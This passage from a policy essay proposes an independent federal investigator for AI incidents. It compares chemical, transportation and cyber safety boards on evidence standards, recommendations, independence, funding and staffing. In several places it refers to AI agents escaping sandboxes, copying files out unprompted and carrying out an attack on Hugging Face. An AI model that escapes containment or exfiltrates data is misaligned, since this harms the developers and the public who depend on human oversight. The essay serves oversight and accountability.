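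In the invented case, the mixed account and the employee's account have a combined probability of about 94%, and in both the agent copied files out unprompted. The investigator could confirm that claim if the outside server's operator has verified the transfer. The investigator would put the probability that there was a planned test at about 84%, which is probable but below the threshold. The overall verdict would be "partly confirmed."

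Recommendations should not have to meet the same threshold as verdicts. If there is a 71% chance that an agent found a way out of a sandbox, the developer should close the route immediately. An investigator can recommend that while its verdict on the incident is still "undetermined."

### When lost evidence counts against the company

Missing evidence should affect the verdict only if its loss is more likely under one account than the other. An investigator learns almost nothing if the company deleted a log under its normal 30-day policy before anyone complained, but quite a lot if an employee deleted it the day after a preservation order arrived. If such a deletion were three times as likely under the employee's account, the original odds of 12 to 5 in favor of that account would become 36 to 5, or about 88%.

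In American federal courts, if a party to a lawsuit loses electronic evidence it should have kept, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the evidence was unfavorable to that party, but only if the party meant to deprive the other side of it. The judge can't do this if the party was merely careless.

The proposed investigator should follow that rule for deliberate destruction, but it could be a little stricter about carelessness. If a company accidentally breaks its preservation duty, the investigator should not assume the worst, but it should stop giving the company the benefit of the doubt on any point the missing record would have settled. Otherwise companies would have little reason to be careful. The same should apply if a company switched off its usual logging shortly before the incident and cannot explain why. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that logging practices can suppress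 useful traces, so a missing record may never have existed.

The investigator should limit what it infers from missing evidence. A missing network log can support a claim that files left the company, but not a claim about why the agent sent them. The investigator should never confirm an incident on missing evidence alone. It also needs to find out who destroyed the evidence, since an agent with administrator access could have deleted the logs. At West, the CSB accused another government agency of destroying some of the evidence the CSB needed.

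### From first notice to final report

The US Chemical Safety Board told Senator Boxer that it expected its investigation of the explosion in West, Texas, to take 12 to 18 months, but it took 33. An AI investigator needs to be faster, but it may have to retract a cause that it publishes too early. It should therefore publish the facts well before it explains them.

| Time since the report or petition | Step |
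|---|---|
| Day 1 | Order the company to preserve the evidence |
| Day 14 | Decide whether to open a full investigation, and publish its scope |
| Day 45 | Publish a factual statement |
| Month 4 | Finish most interviews and reruns, and send the factual record to the parties |
| Month 5 | Receive the parties' proposed findings |
| Month 7 | Send the draft report for review of confidential material |
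| Month 9 | Vote, and publish the final report with any dissents |

The factual statement should describe what the two sides agree on, where they differ, and which records the investigator has secured or could not find. In the invented case, it would report that the company's log shows a transfer, that the company has produced a test plan, and that investigators have not yet authenticated either. It should not suggest a cause. The NTSB follows a similar practice and usually publishes a preliminary report on a major air accident within about a month.

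Urgent recommendations should not wait for any of these dates. If another developer's sandbox might have the same weakness, the investigator should warn that developer the same day.

Nine months is ambitious for a complicated incident, and a dispute over a single subpoena could use up much of that time. The investigator should still publish on time, mark the affected question "undetermined," and issue a supplement when the evidence arrives.

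## Do an investigator's findings lead to change?

An investigator's findings often lead to change, but it can take years. CSB's *FAQ Categories* describes the board's recommendations as "not mandatory," and the NTSB's aren't mandatory either. A company has to decide whether to spend the money, or a regulator has to write a rule. Federal regulators usually have to invite public comment and weigh the costs of a new rule, and a safety board that could order changes would bypass both steps.

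### The duty to reply

Some regulators can refuse a recommendation but must explain why. By law, the Environmental Protection Agency and OSHA have 180 days to answer the Chemical Safety Board in writing. The Department of Transportation has 90 days to answer the National Transportation Safety Board, and must say whether it will adopt all, part or none of a recommendation and give a timetable for anything it accepts. These laws don't require companies, trade associations or state governments to reply.

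There is no penalty for missing the deadlines. In the early 2000s, the CSB asked OSHA to regulate reactive chemicals more strictly. EHS Today's *OSHA misses reactive chemical deadline* reports that OSHA still had not replied more than six months later.

A reply can also fail to address the recommendation. After an accident, the NTSB asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to remind its inspectors of existing guidance on the risks of airline mergers, bankruptcies and heavy staff turnover. The FAA answered that it had already told inspectors about the accident in a daily bulletin. The NTSB pointed out that the bulletin predated the recommendation and did not emphasize the guidance, and in 2025 it gave up. But it published the FAA's answer beside its own, so readers can judge which agency was right.

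### What "closed" means

By September 30, 2025, the CSB had closed 902 of its 1,025 recommendations (88%), according to its *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). A more recent count on the CSB website is 932 of 1,061, also 88%.

These are closure rates, and the share of recommendations adopted is lower. The CSB closes a recommendation when the recipient has done what it asked or something equally good. It also closes one when the recipient refuses and further argument seems pointless, when the plant has shut down, or when a better recommendation replaces it. CSB's *Recommendations Statistics*, an archived breakdown from 2017, lists 599 closed recommendations. Recipients had acted on 523 of them and refused or ignored 23, and the board had dropped or replaced the other 53. The closure rate was 76%, but recipients had acted on only 66% of all recommendations issued.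 If the proportions among closed recommendations have stayed the same, the adoption rate is now about 77%.

The NTSB's figures need similar care. In 2025 it closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, a success rate of 90%. *Safety Recommendations*, an NTSB web page updated in August 2026, gives 67 and 9 for the same year, a rate of 88%. The board does not explain why the counts differ, though the rates are close.

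Both rates leave out open recommendations, including some that the recipient has already refused. According to NTSB's *Status Explanation*, the board keeps a recommendation open if it thinks the recipient might change its mind. At the end of 2025, 197 recommendations to the Department of Transportation's agencies and the Coast Guard were open with an unacceptable response, including 60 to the FAA and 62 to the highway safety regulator. These agencies had satisfied the board on only 36 recommendations that year. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) covers all recipients and may be a better guide to the long run. The acceptance rate stayed between 80% and 83% from 1988 to 2008.

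A company can also adopt a recommendation and later abandon it. In 2007 the EPA's inspector general reported in *U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board Should Track Adherence* that the CSB never checked whether this had happened. The board now surveys recipients of its major closed recommendations from time to time, according to its *Recommendation Statuses*.

### Fifty years of asking for valves

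When a gas pipeline bursts, the fire burns until the valves on either side of the break close. Automatic or remote-controlled valves save the time it takes to send a mechanic. In 1971, the NTSB published a study of these delays and asked the Department of Transportation to develop standards for shutting down broken pipelines quickly.

In March 1994 a pipeline exploded beside an apartment complex in Edison, New Jersey, and the operator needed about two and a half hours to stop the gas. The NTSB then asked the regulator to speed up a requirement for automatic or remote valves on high-pressure pipelines in urban areas. The rule that followed in 2003 let each operator decide whether to install the valves, based on its own risk analysis. PG&E considered them in 2006 and concluded that they would do little for safety because most of the harm happens in the first moments. Four years later one of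 its pipelines exploded in San Bruno, and gas flowed for 95 minutes.

In 2011 the NTSB asked PHMSA to directly require the valves in populated areas. In January 2012 Congress told the department to write a rule within two years, if appropriate, but only for pipelines built or entirely replaced after the rule came out. PHMSA proposed the rule in February 2020 and issued it in April 2022, 51 years after the NTSB's study.

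The rule covers new and replaced pipelines at least six inches across, and operators must close the valves within 30 minutes of identifying a rupture. It applies to existing pipelines only if the operator replaces at least two miles of pipe within a five-mile stretch over two years. The San Bruno pipeline dated from 1956, so the rule would not have required the valves there. In 2023 a federal appeals court struck the rule down for gathering lines, which carry gas and oil from wells, because PHMSA had not properly justified the cost.

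The NTSB found that the lack of these valves had made San Bruno worse. Gas that burns for an hour and a half destroys more houses and keeps firefighters away. The regulators and the industry had reasonable objections, since digging up old pipelines to add valves is expensive and PG&E was right that no valve can save someone who dies in the first seconds. Cost is a common reason for delay. The Arnolt Center's *Up in the Air*, an analysis by journalists at Indiana University and their partners, blames costs and competing priorities for leaving aviation safety improvements "in limbo for years."

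The CSB has slow cases too. In March 2026 it closed a recommendation to California's governor and legislature that came from its investigation of a 2012 refinery fire in Richmond (Chemical Facility Security News, *CSB Updated the Status of 8 Investigation Recommendations*, 2026).

### Six weeks at Reagan National

The NTSB can also get results quickly. On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. In March, long before it finished its investigation, the board issued urgent recommendations about helicopter traffic near the airport. The secretary of transportation acted on them immediately.

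The rest of the case has gone less well. The board adopted its final report in January 2026, with 50 recommendations. Six months later its chair, Jennifer Homendy, complained that "we are no closer today" to fixing many of the problems, according to WTOP's *NTSB chair pleads for urgency from Congress* (2026). The urgent recommendations had the advantage of coming while the accident was still in the news, and the government could restrict a helicopter route without buying equipment or passing a law.

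Companies sometimes make changes before the board recommends anything. After a Boston-area streetcar ran a red signal and derailed in October 2024, investigators could not work out why the operator had failed to stop, because the streetcar had no video recorder. They explained the value of recorders to the transit authority, which began installing them on all its streetcars the following April. An investigator of AI incidents could similarly persuade developers to improve their logs.

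### Candor and influence

The usual argument for an investigator without enforcement powers is that people will tell it more. Wei and Heim's finding about trust supports this, but the evidence is weaker for companies. Transocean and Exxon both fought the CSB in court even though it could not punish them. Bayer tried to keep information confidential partly because the CSB might recommend that the company store less of a dangerous chemical, so it evidently did not expect to be able to ignore even a non-binding recommendation. Public pressure can give a safety board influence, but that influence also gives companies a reason to share less.

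In the valve case, the NTSB had persuaded Congress by 2012, but PHMSA, which had the power to write a rule, took another ten years. If the NTSB had been able to write the rule itself, it would have faced the same arguments about cost and the same lawsuits. It would also have had a reason to defend its own rule after the next explosion. The case shows how serious it can be when a recommendation isn't acted on, but it is weak support for the argument that a body gets ignored because it cannot give orders.

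It is better to keep enforcement separate from investigation and make the investigator's recommendations harder to ignore. The investigator may lose some influence over a stubborn company, but it will have a better chance of learning what went wrong.

### Reports and damages suits

In a damages suit over an accident, federal law bars both the people suing and the company they sue from using the CSB's conclusions, findings or recommendations as evidence (42 U.S.C. 7412(r)(6)(G)). The same applies to any part of an NTSB report (49 U.S.C. 1154(b)).

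Plenty of evidence remains usable. The NTSB's regulations distinguish the board's report from its investigators' factual reports, and the bar does not cover the factual reports. Investigators can testify once about what they saw and measured, but cannot give opinions. A family suing a pipeline company could therefore use the measurements of a broken weld and hire its own expert to explain why it failed.

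The bar encourages companies to be candid and allows for the board's looser standard of evidence. It also keeps juries from simply adopting an official verdict. The limits on testimony keep investigators from spending their time as expert witnesses. But because of the bar, victims may have to pay an expert to repeat work that taxpayers have already funded. An investigator of AI incidents could reduce that cost by publishing its full factual record, except for the secrets and staff statements it has to protect.

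### Nobody to receive the recommendations

If the NTSB wants a new pipeline rule, it writes to PHMSA, the pipeline regulator. No American regulator has a comparable responsibility for frontier AI. The Federal Trade Commission and the Commerce Department have some power over developers, but neither has to reply to a safety investigator. An AI investigator would have to address most of its recommendations to the developers, who are not required to reply to the existing safety boards.

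One solution is to let the investigating agency order the changes. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025), Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, proposes a system with three stages:

- Before releasing a frontier model, the developer writes a "national security case," a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk. Anything that weakens a claim in that argument counts as an incident.
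- The developer reports an incident within 24 hours of discovering it, and a government agency coordinates an emergency response if necessary.
- The agency investigates the cause and can require all relevant developers to improve their security and safety procedures.

The last power would be very useful if several developers had the same weakness, because the agency would not have to persuade each one. Ortega supports it by comparing it with aviation, where the NTSB investigates and the FAA then writes rules. But the proposal gives both jobs to one agency, which would later have to investigate accidents at companies that had followed its orders. A mistaken finding would also bind the whole industry.

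The definition of an incident also has a weakness, because the developer writes the claims and could keep them vague. The proposal covers only models that the public can use, so it would not have covered the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. Ortega notes that developers could write similar arguments for internal models.

### Urgent recommendations with a published reply

The alternative is to leave the decision with the developer but require it to answer publicly. The investigator would send an urgent recommendation to every frontier developer that might have the same problem. After the attack on Hugging Face, for example, it could have asked them to stop giving test agents a shared login. Each developer would have 72 hours to accept the recommendation, refuse it or propose another solution. If a recommendation was not urgent, developers would have 30 days. A senior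 executive would sign the reply, and the investigator would publish it once any security flaw was fixed.

A court could fine a developer for lying or for failing to reply to a recommendation, but not for refusing to follow it. Some refusals will be right, and the NTSB has a separate category for cases where the recipient convinces it that a recommendation would not work or would cause new problems.

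The investigator could catch some of these mistakes by showing developers a draft. The U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* requires the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to send the secretary of energy a draft at least 30 days before making a formal recommendation. If an AI agent had escaped, one day to review the draft would be more suitable.

The investigator should also avoid calling a recommendation "closed." It could instead state whether the developer has promised a change, whether investigators have tested that change, or whether the developer has refused to make it. The investigator should repeat important tests when a developer releases a new model or rebuilds its sandbox, since a survey every few years would be too slow.

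If a developer refused to fix something dangerous, the investigator would need to refer the matter to an agency that could act. One candidate is the Department of Homeland Security. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Congress is considering, would let the department intervene when a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Shutting down a model is a drastic way to fix a badly configured sandbox, so a regulator with milder powers would still be useful.

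This approach relies on public embarrassment, which some companies may not respond to. If developers regularly refused sound recommendations, the public record of those refusals would give Congress a good reason to adopt something closer to Ortega's proposal, preferably with a separate agency issuing the orders.

### Lawsuits and congressional inquiries

Others are already trying to establish what happened. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Attorneys general in other states have also taken an interest. A lawsuit obliges the company to preserve relevant evidence and can produce internal messages and sworn testimony, but it can also make employees much less willing to talk to anyone else.

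Criminal law is hard to apply to these incidents. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, requires intent to access a computer without authorization. In many of the known cases, no human asked the agent to break in, as Johnson (2026) explains in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*. Senator Josh Hawley has suggested changing the law to make developers criminally liable for their agents' hacking. That might deter carelessness, but it would give staff a stronger reason to invoke the Fifth Amendment.

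Ten days after OpenAI's disclosure, a coalition of advocacy groups and academics urged Congress to investigate immediately, in Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). At a House Oversight Committee hearing on December 2, Democrats promised investigations when the new Congress meets in January. Republicans put more emphasis on using existing laws, and one of them, Eric Burlison, asked how effective a regulation could be if the technology changed during the two or three years it took to write. His question is a good argument for urgent recommendations, which can be ready in days.

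Congressional committees can subpoena witnesses and question executives in public, but they are partisan, and their members may care more about memorable exchanges than about using logs to establish the order of events. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, told the December hearing that such incidents "trace back to human decisions." That is a reasonable hypothesis, but someone still has to find out who made those decisions and what they knew.

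### What to share and what to withhold

The investigator should share facts with these inquiries but keep its interviews and internal deliberations out of them.

| Material | Who can have it |
|---|---|
| Factual statements and test results | Everyone, at the same time |
| Original logs and transcripts | Agencies and litigants that could lawfully obtain them from the developer |
| Staff interviews and anonymous tips | Nobody outside the investigation, except in a case about lying to the investigator or obstructing it |
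| Draft findings and internal discussions | Nobody outside the investigation, apart from drafts that the developer and other parties need to check |
| Final verdicts | Everyone, but not as evidence in a suit over the incident |

The last rule should be broader than the existing bars, which apply to suits for damages. A state might instead seek civil penalties or an order to change a company's practices, which would raise the same concerns about standards of proof and candor.

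With authenticated copies of the logs, California's lawyers and OpenAI's could argue about what the records meant without first arguing about whether they were genuine. The investigator should record what it gives to whom. If it finds signs that someone deliberately released an agent, it should tell the Justice Department which records to look at without handing over that person's statement.

The Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over what they say in official proceedings, so a member could read a developer's training methods aloud at a hearing without legal consequences. As an extra precaution, congressional committees should read the most sensitive passages of the confidential report at the investigator's office.

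The investigator should also publish on its normal schedule, even if a trial is pending, so that other developers do not have to wait for a verdict or a settlement.

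## Who should appoint, pay and staff the investigator?

An investigator's independence depends on who appoints and removes its leaders, who funds it, who chooses its cases and who controls the publication of its reports. Without that independence, it can be weak even if it has strong legal powers.

METR's inquiry at OpenAI did badly on all four tests, since the company invited the investigators, supplied their computing credits, chose the dates and could redact the report. No public body can pass every test perfectly, because somebody has to appoint its members and approve its budget. But Congress can divide those powers among people who don't share an interest in the result.

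| Test | CSB | NTSB | Cyber Safety Review Board, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | The president nominates and the Senate confirms; the law allows removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance | The same, with at most three of the five members from one party | Homeland Security officials chose the outside members and could dismiss them |
| Money | Annual vote in Congress, $14 million in fiscal 2026 | Annual vote in Congress, roughly $140 million | The Department of Homeland Security's budget |
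| Choice of cases | The board, within duties set by law | The board, within duties set by law | The president or the homeland security secretary could order a review |
| Publication | The board votes | The board votes | The department received each report and released it |

### The CSB's empty seats

The CSB has strong independence in publishing, since no agency or court can review its reports, but its funding and appointments have been weak points. President Trump's first administration repeatedly proposed closing the board. The second did so again in its fiscal 2026 budget, arguing that the board duplicated work at the EPA and OSHA and that agencies with the power to write rules should do that work. Congress had created the board on the opposite reasoning. It funded the board anyway, but the White House still wanted to close it in 2026.

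A president can also weaken the board by not nominating anyone, which doesn't require winning a vote. Three of its five seats were empty in May 2026. For most of 2020 and 2021, its only member was the chair, Katherine Lemos.

Filling the seats doesn't prevent conflict among board members. In January 2015 the chair, Rafael Moure-Eraso, and one ally outvoted the third member late at night to give the chair more control over the agency. Members of Congress from both parties were already unhappy with his management, and he resigned that March. Lemos resigned in 2022, a few months after two new members joined her. She said the board's recent priorities had eroded her confidence in it.

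These disputes were partly about how much the chair could do without the other members. The law creating an AI investigator should let the chair manage the staff but not open, close or delay a case alone. It should also require the staff to publish the factual record if the members have not voted within 60 days of receiving a final draft, so that an empty or deadlocked board cannot block publication. The staff should leave out only what the neutral officer has agreed to protect.

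### The NTSB and the power to dismiss

The NTSB has about ten times the CSB's budget and much stronger support in Congress, probably because members of Congress fly a lot and plane crashes frighten voters. But NTSB board members have less job security than the law suggests. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed Alvin Brown, the board's Democratic vice chairman, before his term ended, and Brown sued.

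The same month, in *Trump v. Wilcox*, the Supreme Court let the president keep members of two federal employment boards out of office while they challenged their dismissals. It thought the government would probably show that both boards exercised considerable executive power. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a dismissed member of the Federal Trade Commission, the Court then took up the 1935 precedent on which most protections against such dismissals rest.

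A body that only investigates has a stronger claim to protection from presidential dismissal than one that writes rules or imposes penalties. The NTSB's claim is weakened because it also decides appeals against enforcement actions, so Congress should not give the proposed investigator a similar role. Congress should also assume that a president may be able to dismiss the investigator's members at will.

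Requiring the president to give notice before removing the investigator would help only a little. The law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice before removing an inspector general, but in January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 without doing so. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

Limiting what a president can achieve by dismissing members would be more useful. A career chief investigator with ordinary civil service protection should be able to order a company to preserve evidence, and should lead each case from start to finish. The members would vote on the findings. A president who replaced them could still change the conclusions, but readers could compare the new ones with a factual record that the members had not written.

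The NTSB's experience since Brown's dismissal is somewhat reassuring. The board finished its report on the collision near Reagan National with one fewer member and directed many of its recommendations at the government. But a board might be less bold if the president had a personal interest in the company under investigation.

### The rise and fall of the Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021, after Russian hackers used SolarWinds software to break into federal agencies. PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI* describes the plan as a call for NTSB-style investigations. The board began work in 2022 with about 15 part-time members from federal agencies, companies and research groups. Tarah Wheeler, who runs a security company, told a U.S. Senate committee in 2024 that the board "should be a critical line in our defenses"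 against attacks by the Chinese and Russian governments.

Case selection at the Cyber Safety Review Board was poor from the start. Biden's order required the board to begin with the SolarWinds attack, but the administration had it study a flaw in the widely used software Log4j instead. The board never published a review of SolarWinds.

Its best work was an April 2024 report on Microsoft. Hackers linked to China had obtained one of the company's digital signing keys and used it to forge logins and read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the secretary of commerce. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also found that Microsoft had published a theory of how it lost the key, later realized that it lacked the evidence, and corrected the theory only months later, after the board had asked about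 it repeatedly.

Microsoft cooperated even though the board had no subpoena power. This is good evidence that a voluntary official inquiry can still produce a harsh report. But Microsoft sells a lot of software to the government, which gave it a strong reason to cooperate. A developer with few federal contracts might have been less helpful.

The board's industry members were experts with obvious conflicts. Its deputy chair, Heather Adkins, worked for Google, a Microsoft competitor, and did not take part in the Microsoft review. Dmitri Alperovitch, who replaced her, had co-founded CrowdStrike, another competitor, but had since left it. There is no sign that these ties distorted the report, but they gave Microsoft's defenders an easy objection.

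On January 20, 2025, the day Trump returned to office, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed every member of its advisory committees, including this board. The board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies, and never finished. The department could do this with a memo because the board was created by executive order. The CSB has survived much more sustained opposition because Congress established it by statute.

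### Comparing the AI proposals

Common Dreams quotes Arnold and Llerena's proposal for a federal body that would work with outside experts such as METR. Of the current proposals, this is the closest to a safety investigator. The others would either check companies in advance or depend on the company's consent.

| Proposal | Trigger | Compulsory power | Access | Publication | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
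| Arnold and Llerena's federal body | Clear triggers tied to an incident | Documents and testimony | Its own staff and outside experts examine the systems | Tells the public what happened, with protection for some confidential information | Modeled on the NTSB |
| The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers | Assessments that do not depend on an incident | The law makes the largest developers undergo assessment | Safety framework, governance, monitoring of risks and repairs | Reports go to the Commerce Department, and developers must justify redactions | Commerce licenses only verifiers that show independence from the AI industry |
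| Amodei's embedded evaluators | None, because they are always there | None beyond the access they already have | The same as an employee's | A right to publish | Depends on who hires them and who can end their access |
| Voluntary inquiry by a nonprofit | The company's invitation | None | Whatever the company agrees to | The company may redact | No duty to the company, but a need for future invitations |

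The bipartisan bill for a cyber and AI review board could add a fifth model. DiMolfetta reported that it appeared amid a series of technology outages, alongside proposed safeguards for the federal government's own AI agents. Having one board cover both cyber and AI makes sense because most containment failures so far have also been cyberattacks. But the new board could fail as the old one did if Congress gave it no subpoena power or let one department choose its cases.

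The rules for private verifiers are the most detailed. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' bill, applicants for a license must explain their methods and disclose their funding. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must revoke the license of a verifier that loses its independence or whose methods become obsolete. A verifier can also lose its license if a model it has verified turns out to be too dangerous, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

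That last rule gives verifiers a good reason to be careful before an accident, but it adds to an auditor's usual reasons to be defensive afterward. The verifier's license is at risk if an agent escapes through a weakness the verifier missed, but may be safe if the developer ignored a warning. The rule could also encourage verifiers to list every conceivable weakness, so that they can point to a warning whatever happens.

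The bill also requires an annual audit of whether a large developer follows its own safety framework. The developer hires and may pay the auditor, although neither can have a financial interest in the other. Companies buy financial audits the same way, with the same drawback that an auditor who wants to be hired again next year may avoid being too strict.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) still make a good case for verifiers in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*. They expect a market for verification to draw engineers and security researchers out of the AI labs and give insurers an independent way to judge the risk. They also point out that no existing independent body would have discovered the July incidents if the companies had kept quiet. Verifiers might notice some such incidents, and the experts they train would be useful to an investigator.

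Another bill would let people from AI companies serve on a public board. The U.S. Senate's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), introduced by Senator Mark Warner, would create an AI Risk Board within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Five federal officials would each select members, and the commerce secretary would add outside experts, some affiliated with developers. The board would develop tests and best practices rather than investigate incidents, but its rules are a useful precedent for an investigator.

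Members would have to publicly disclose their financial and employment relationships and step aside from decisions that would directly benefit them or their employers. This could work for general advice, but it would work poorly for investigations because there are so few frontier developers. A member from Google would have to step aside from a case about Google, and would also have an interest in a case about OpenAI. Industry experts should advise the proposed investigator on technical questions but not vote on its findings.

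Warner's bill also requires members to leave the board if they fail to get a security clearance or if the commerce secretary decides to restrict their access to classified information. A secretary could use this rule to remove a troublesome member without admitting the reason. An investigator should let members who lose access to classified material keep their seats and work on the many cases that don't involve any.

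### Finding the people

Freedman and Hadfield write that most expertise in frontier AI safety sits inside the companies. They also think that METR, Apollo Research, security companies and large audit firms already have much of what independent verification requires. Both can be true, but few people are available, and even METR borrowed one of its three investigators at OpenAI from another organization.

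Pay makes recruitment harder. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. The general federal pay scale stops at a little under $200,000. Congress lets some financial regulators pay more, and it should let the investigator do so too. Even $400,000 would be a large pay cut for a senior researcher, but it might attract people who have already made money in the industry and want to do something else for a few years.

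The investigator also doesn't need to be staffed by people who can train frontier models. Reconstructing the attack on Hugging Face required people who understood network logs, stolen credentials and the ordinary software that ran the package library. Security companies employ many such people. Others could come from the NTSB and the CSB, whose investigators know how to interview frightened operators and keep looking for underlying causes.

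Universities and nonprofits could lend staff too. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act already lets federal agencies borrow people from universities, state governments and some nonprofits for up to two years, which can be extended by two more. The Act does not cover companies. The investigator should pay borrowed staff itself, because someone still on a university's payroll might hesitate to criticize a company that funds the university's research.

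For rarer skills, the investigator could sign standby contracts with experts before an incident happens. Each expert would agree to a daily rate, confidentiality terms and a check for conflicts, and promise to arrive within 48 hours. If 20 experts each received a retainer of $50,000 and worked 25 days a year at $4,000 a day, the total would be $3 million. Without such contracts, the investigator could spend the first week of a case negotiating them while logs disappeared.

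A rough annual budget might look like this:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 40 technical investigators at $500,000 each, including benefits and overheads | $20 million |
| 30 lawyers, interviewers and support staff at $220,000 each | $6.6 million |
| Computing and secure machines | $8 million |
| Standby experts | $3 million |
| Offices and travel | $2.4 million |
| Total | $40 million |

The computing figure is the least certain, because retraining or many reruns could cost far more than METR's transcript analysis did. On this budget, the investigator would cost almost three times as much as the CSB but less than a third as much as the NTSB.

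### Shares and former employers

Many of the best candidates will have worked for a frontier developer and will own its shares. Federal law prohibits officials from working on matters that affect their own finances, with exceptions for small holdings. Ethics rules generally bar new officials for a year from cases involving a former employer.

The investigator needs stricter rules because it will deal with only a few, very valuable companies. Its staff should own no shares in frontier developers, or in the cloud and chip companies that depend on them, except through diversified funds. They should stay off cases about a former employer for three years, since an investigation may concern decisions their friends made. Officials who have to sell shares can already defer the capital gains tax, which reduces the immediate cost of selling. Employees of a private company may be unable to sell until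 it arranges a sale, and until then they should work only on other companies' cases. But anyone with a large stake should not start work until they have sold it, because a bad result for one developer can raise the value of its rivals.

These rules would reduce the number of staff available for some cases. If 12 of the 40 technical investigators came from three developers in equal numbers, a case at any of the three would exclude four people, which is tolerable. If half the staff had come from one company, a case there would exclude 20, so the investigator should recruit from several companies.

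### A levy or an annual vote

Congress could pay for the investigator through annual appropriations, as it does for the CSB and NTSB. This would keep the investigator accountable to elected politicians, who could cut its budget if it wasted money, but also if a powerful company complained. Annual funding also stops when Congress and the president fail to agree on a budget. The NTSB sent most of its staff home during the 35-day shutdown of 2018–19. A log that a company deletes after 30 days would be gone before such a shutdown ended, unless a preservation duty already covered it.

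The alternative is a levy on frontier developers. The FRONTIER Act defines a "very large" developer partly as one that spends at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. Six companies at that threshold would together spend $20 billion a year, so a levy of only 0.2% of their spending would raise the whole $40 million.

Developers who fund the investigator through a levy might expect influence in return, and the public might suspect they have it. Congress could reduce this risk by setting the rate in law and having the Treasury collect the money, so the investigator never has to ask a company for it. The amount a company pays should not depend on how many incidents it reports or how many investigations it faces. Otherwise developers would have another reason to hide incidents, and the investigator would have a reason to open unnecessary cases.

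A levy would not fully protect the investigator's funding from Congress. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is funded by the Federal Reserve to protect it from annual budget fights, but in 2025 Congress cut the maximum it could receive by almost half. Still, changing a law takes more effort than leaving an agency out of a budget. Ideally, a levy would fund salaries and routine work, along with a reserve large enough for one very expensive investigation. Congress could appropriate more in years when this was not enough, and should review the levy's rate every five years.

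### A new agency or part of an old one

A new agency could take years to start work. The CSB, for example, waited seven years for its first funding. An existing agency already has lawyers, secure offices and a payroll department, and perhaps some technical staff.

The most obvious host is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. A draft House bill would authorize $100 million a year for the center, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. That is two and a half times the budget sketched above. The center could probably start an investigation sooner than anyone else in the government.

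But the center might have tested the model that later escaped, and would then have to ask whether its own tests had missed something. The FRONTIER Act would worsen the problem by having the Commerce Department license the verifiers as well. The department also has to promote American business. An investigator inside it would face the same conflict the NTSB did before Congress removed it from the Department of Transportation.

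Other agencies could acquire similar conflicts. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order emergency action against a dangerous system after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*. If the department decided not to act and the system then did serious damage, the department would be badly placed to investigate. The SAFE AI Act, which three House members outlined in November, combines incident reporting with civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). These powers are sensible for a regulator, but an investigator should not have them.

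The NTSB would be a better host because it doesn't regulate or test AI. It already has experience with subpoenas, a system for involving companies as parties, and a reputation for criticizing the government. But it knows little about AI and already has many transportation accidents to investigate. Congress could create a separate AI board with its own members and budget, and have the NTSB provide the board's offices, payroll and training for the first three years. This would be quicker than starting from nothing, and the board would not have to compete with transportation investigations for staff.

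### The case against a new body

Some politicians doubt that the government needs another agency. Johnson reported that Republicans at the December hearing complained about federal agencies not enforcing existing laws. The argument for a new body will be weaker if the inquiries by the FTC, California and the European Commission produce a full public account of why OpenAI continued its tests, but none of them has a duty to provide one.

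Others have doubted that accident investigation suits computers. When Biden proposed the cyber board, Representative Jim Langevin questioned whether the NTSB model would work in a field with so little regulation, according to PubKGroup. He preferred to analyze data from many incidents to help companies manage risk. Combined data would show which weaknesses are common, but not why the people on call let a particular test continue. It would also be misleading if companies had misunderstood their own incidents, as Anthropic did at first.

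Capture is a more serious risk, because investigators will often depend on the developer's engineers to explain its systems, and some will hope to work for a developer later. They may come to share the developer's view of what is normal even if nobody bribes or threatens them. Restrictions on owning shares in developers and taking jobs with them help reduce the financial conflicts of interest. Hiring staff from other industries would help investigators keep an independent view of what is normal, because someone who has investigated refineries is less likely to accept a failure as normal behavior for AI agents.

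Politics could do more damage than capture. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the White House opposes regulating AI and that only seven of the 26 founding members of a new House caucus on AI safety are Republicans. One administration could leave the investigator's seats empty, and another could use the investigator to harass a company whose executives had supported its opponents. The power to enter computer systems and read staff messages would make such misuse tempting.

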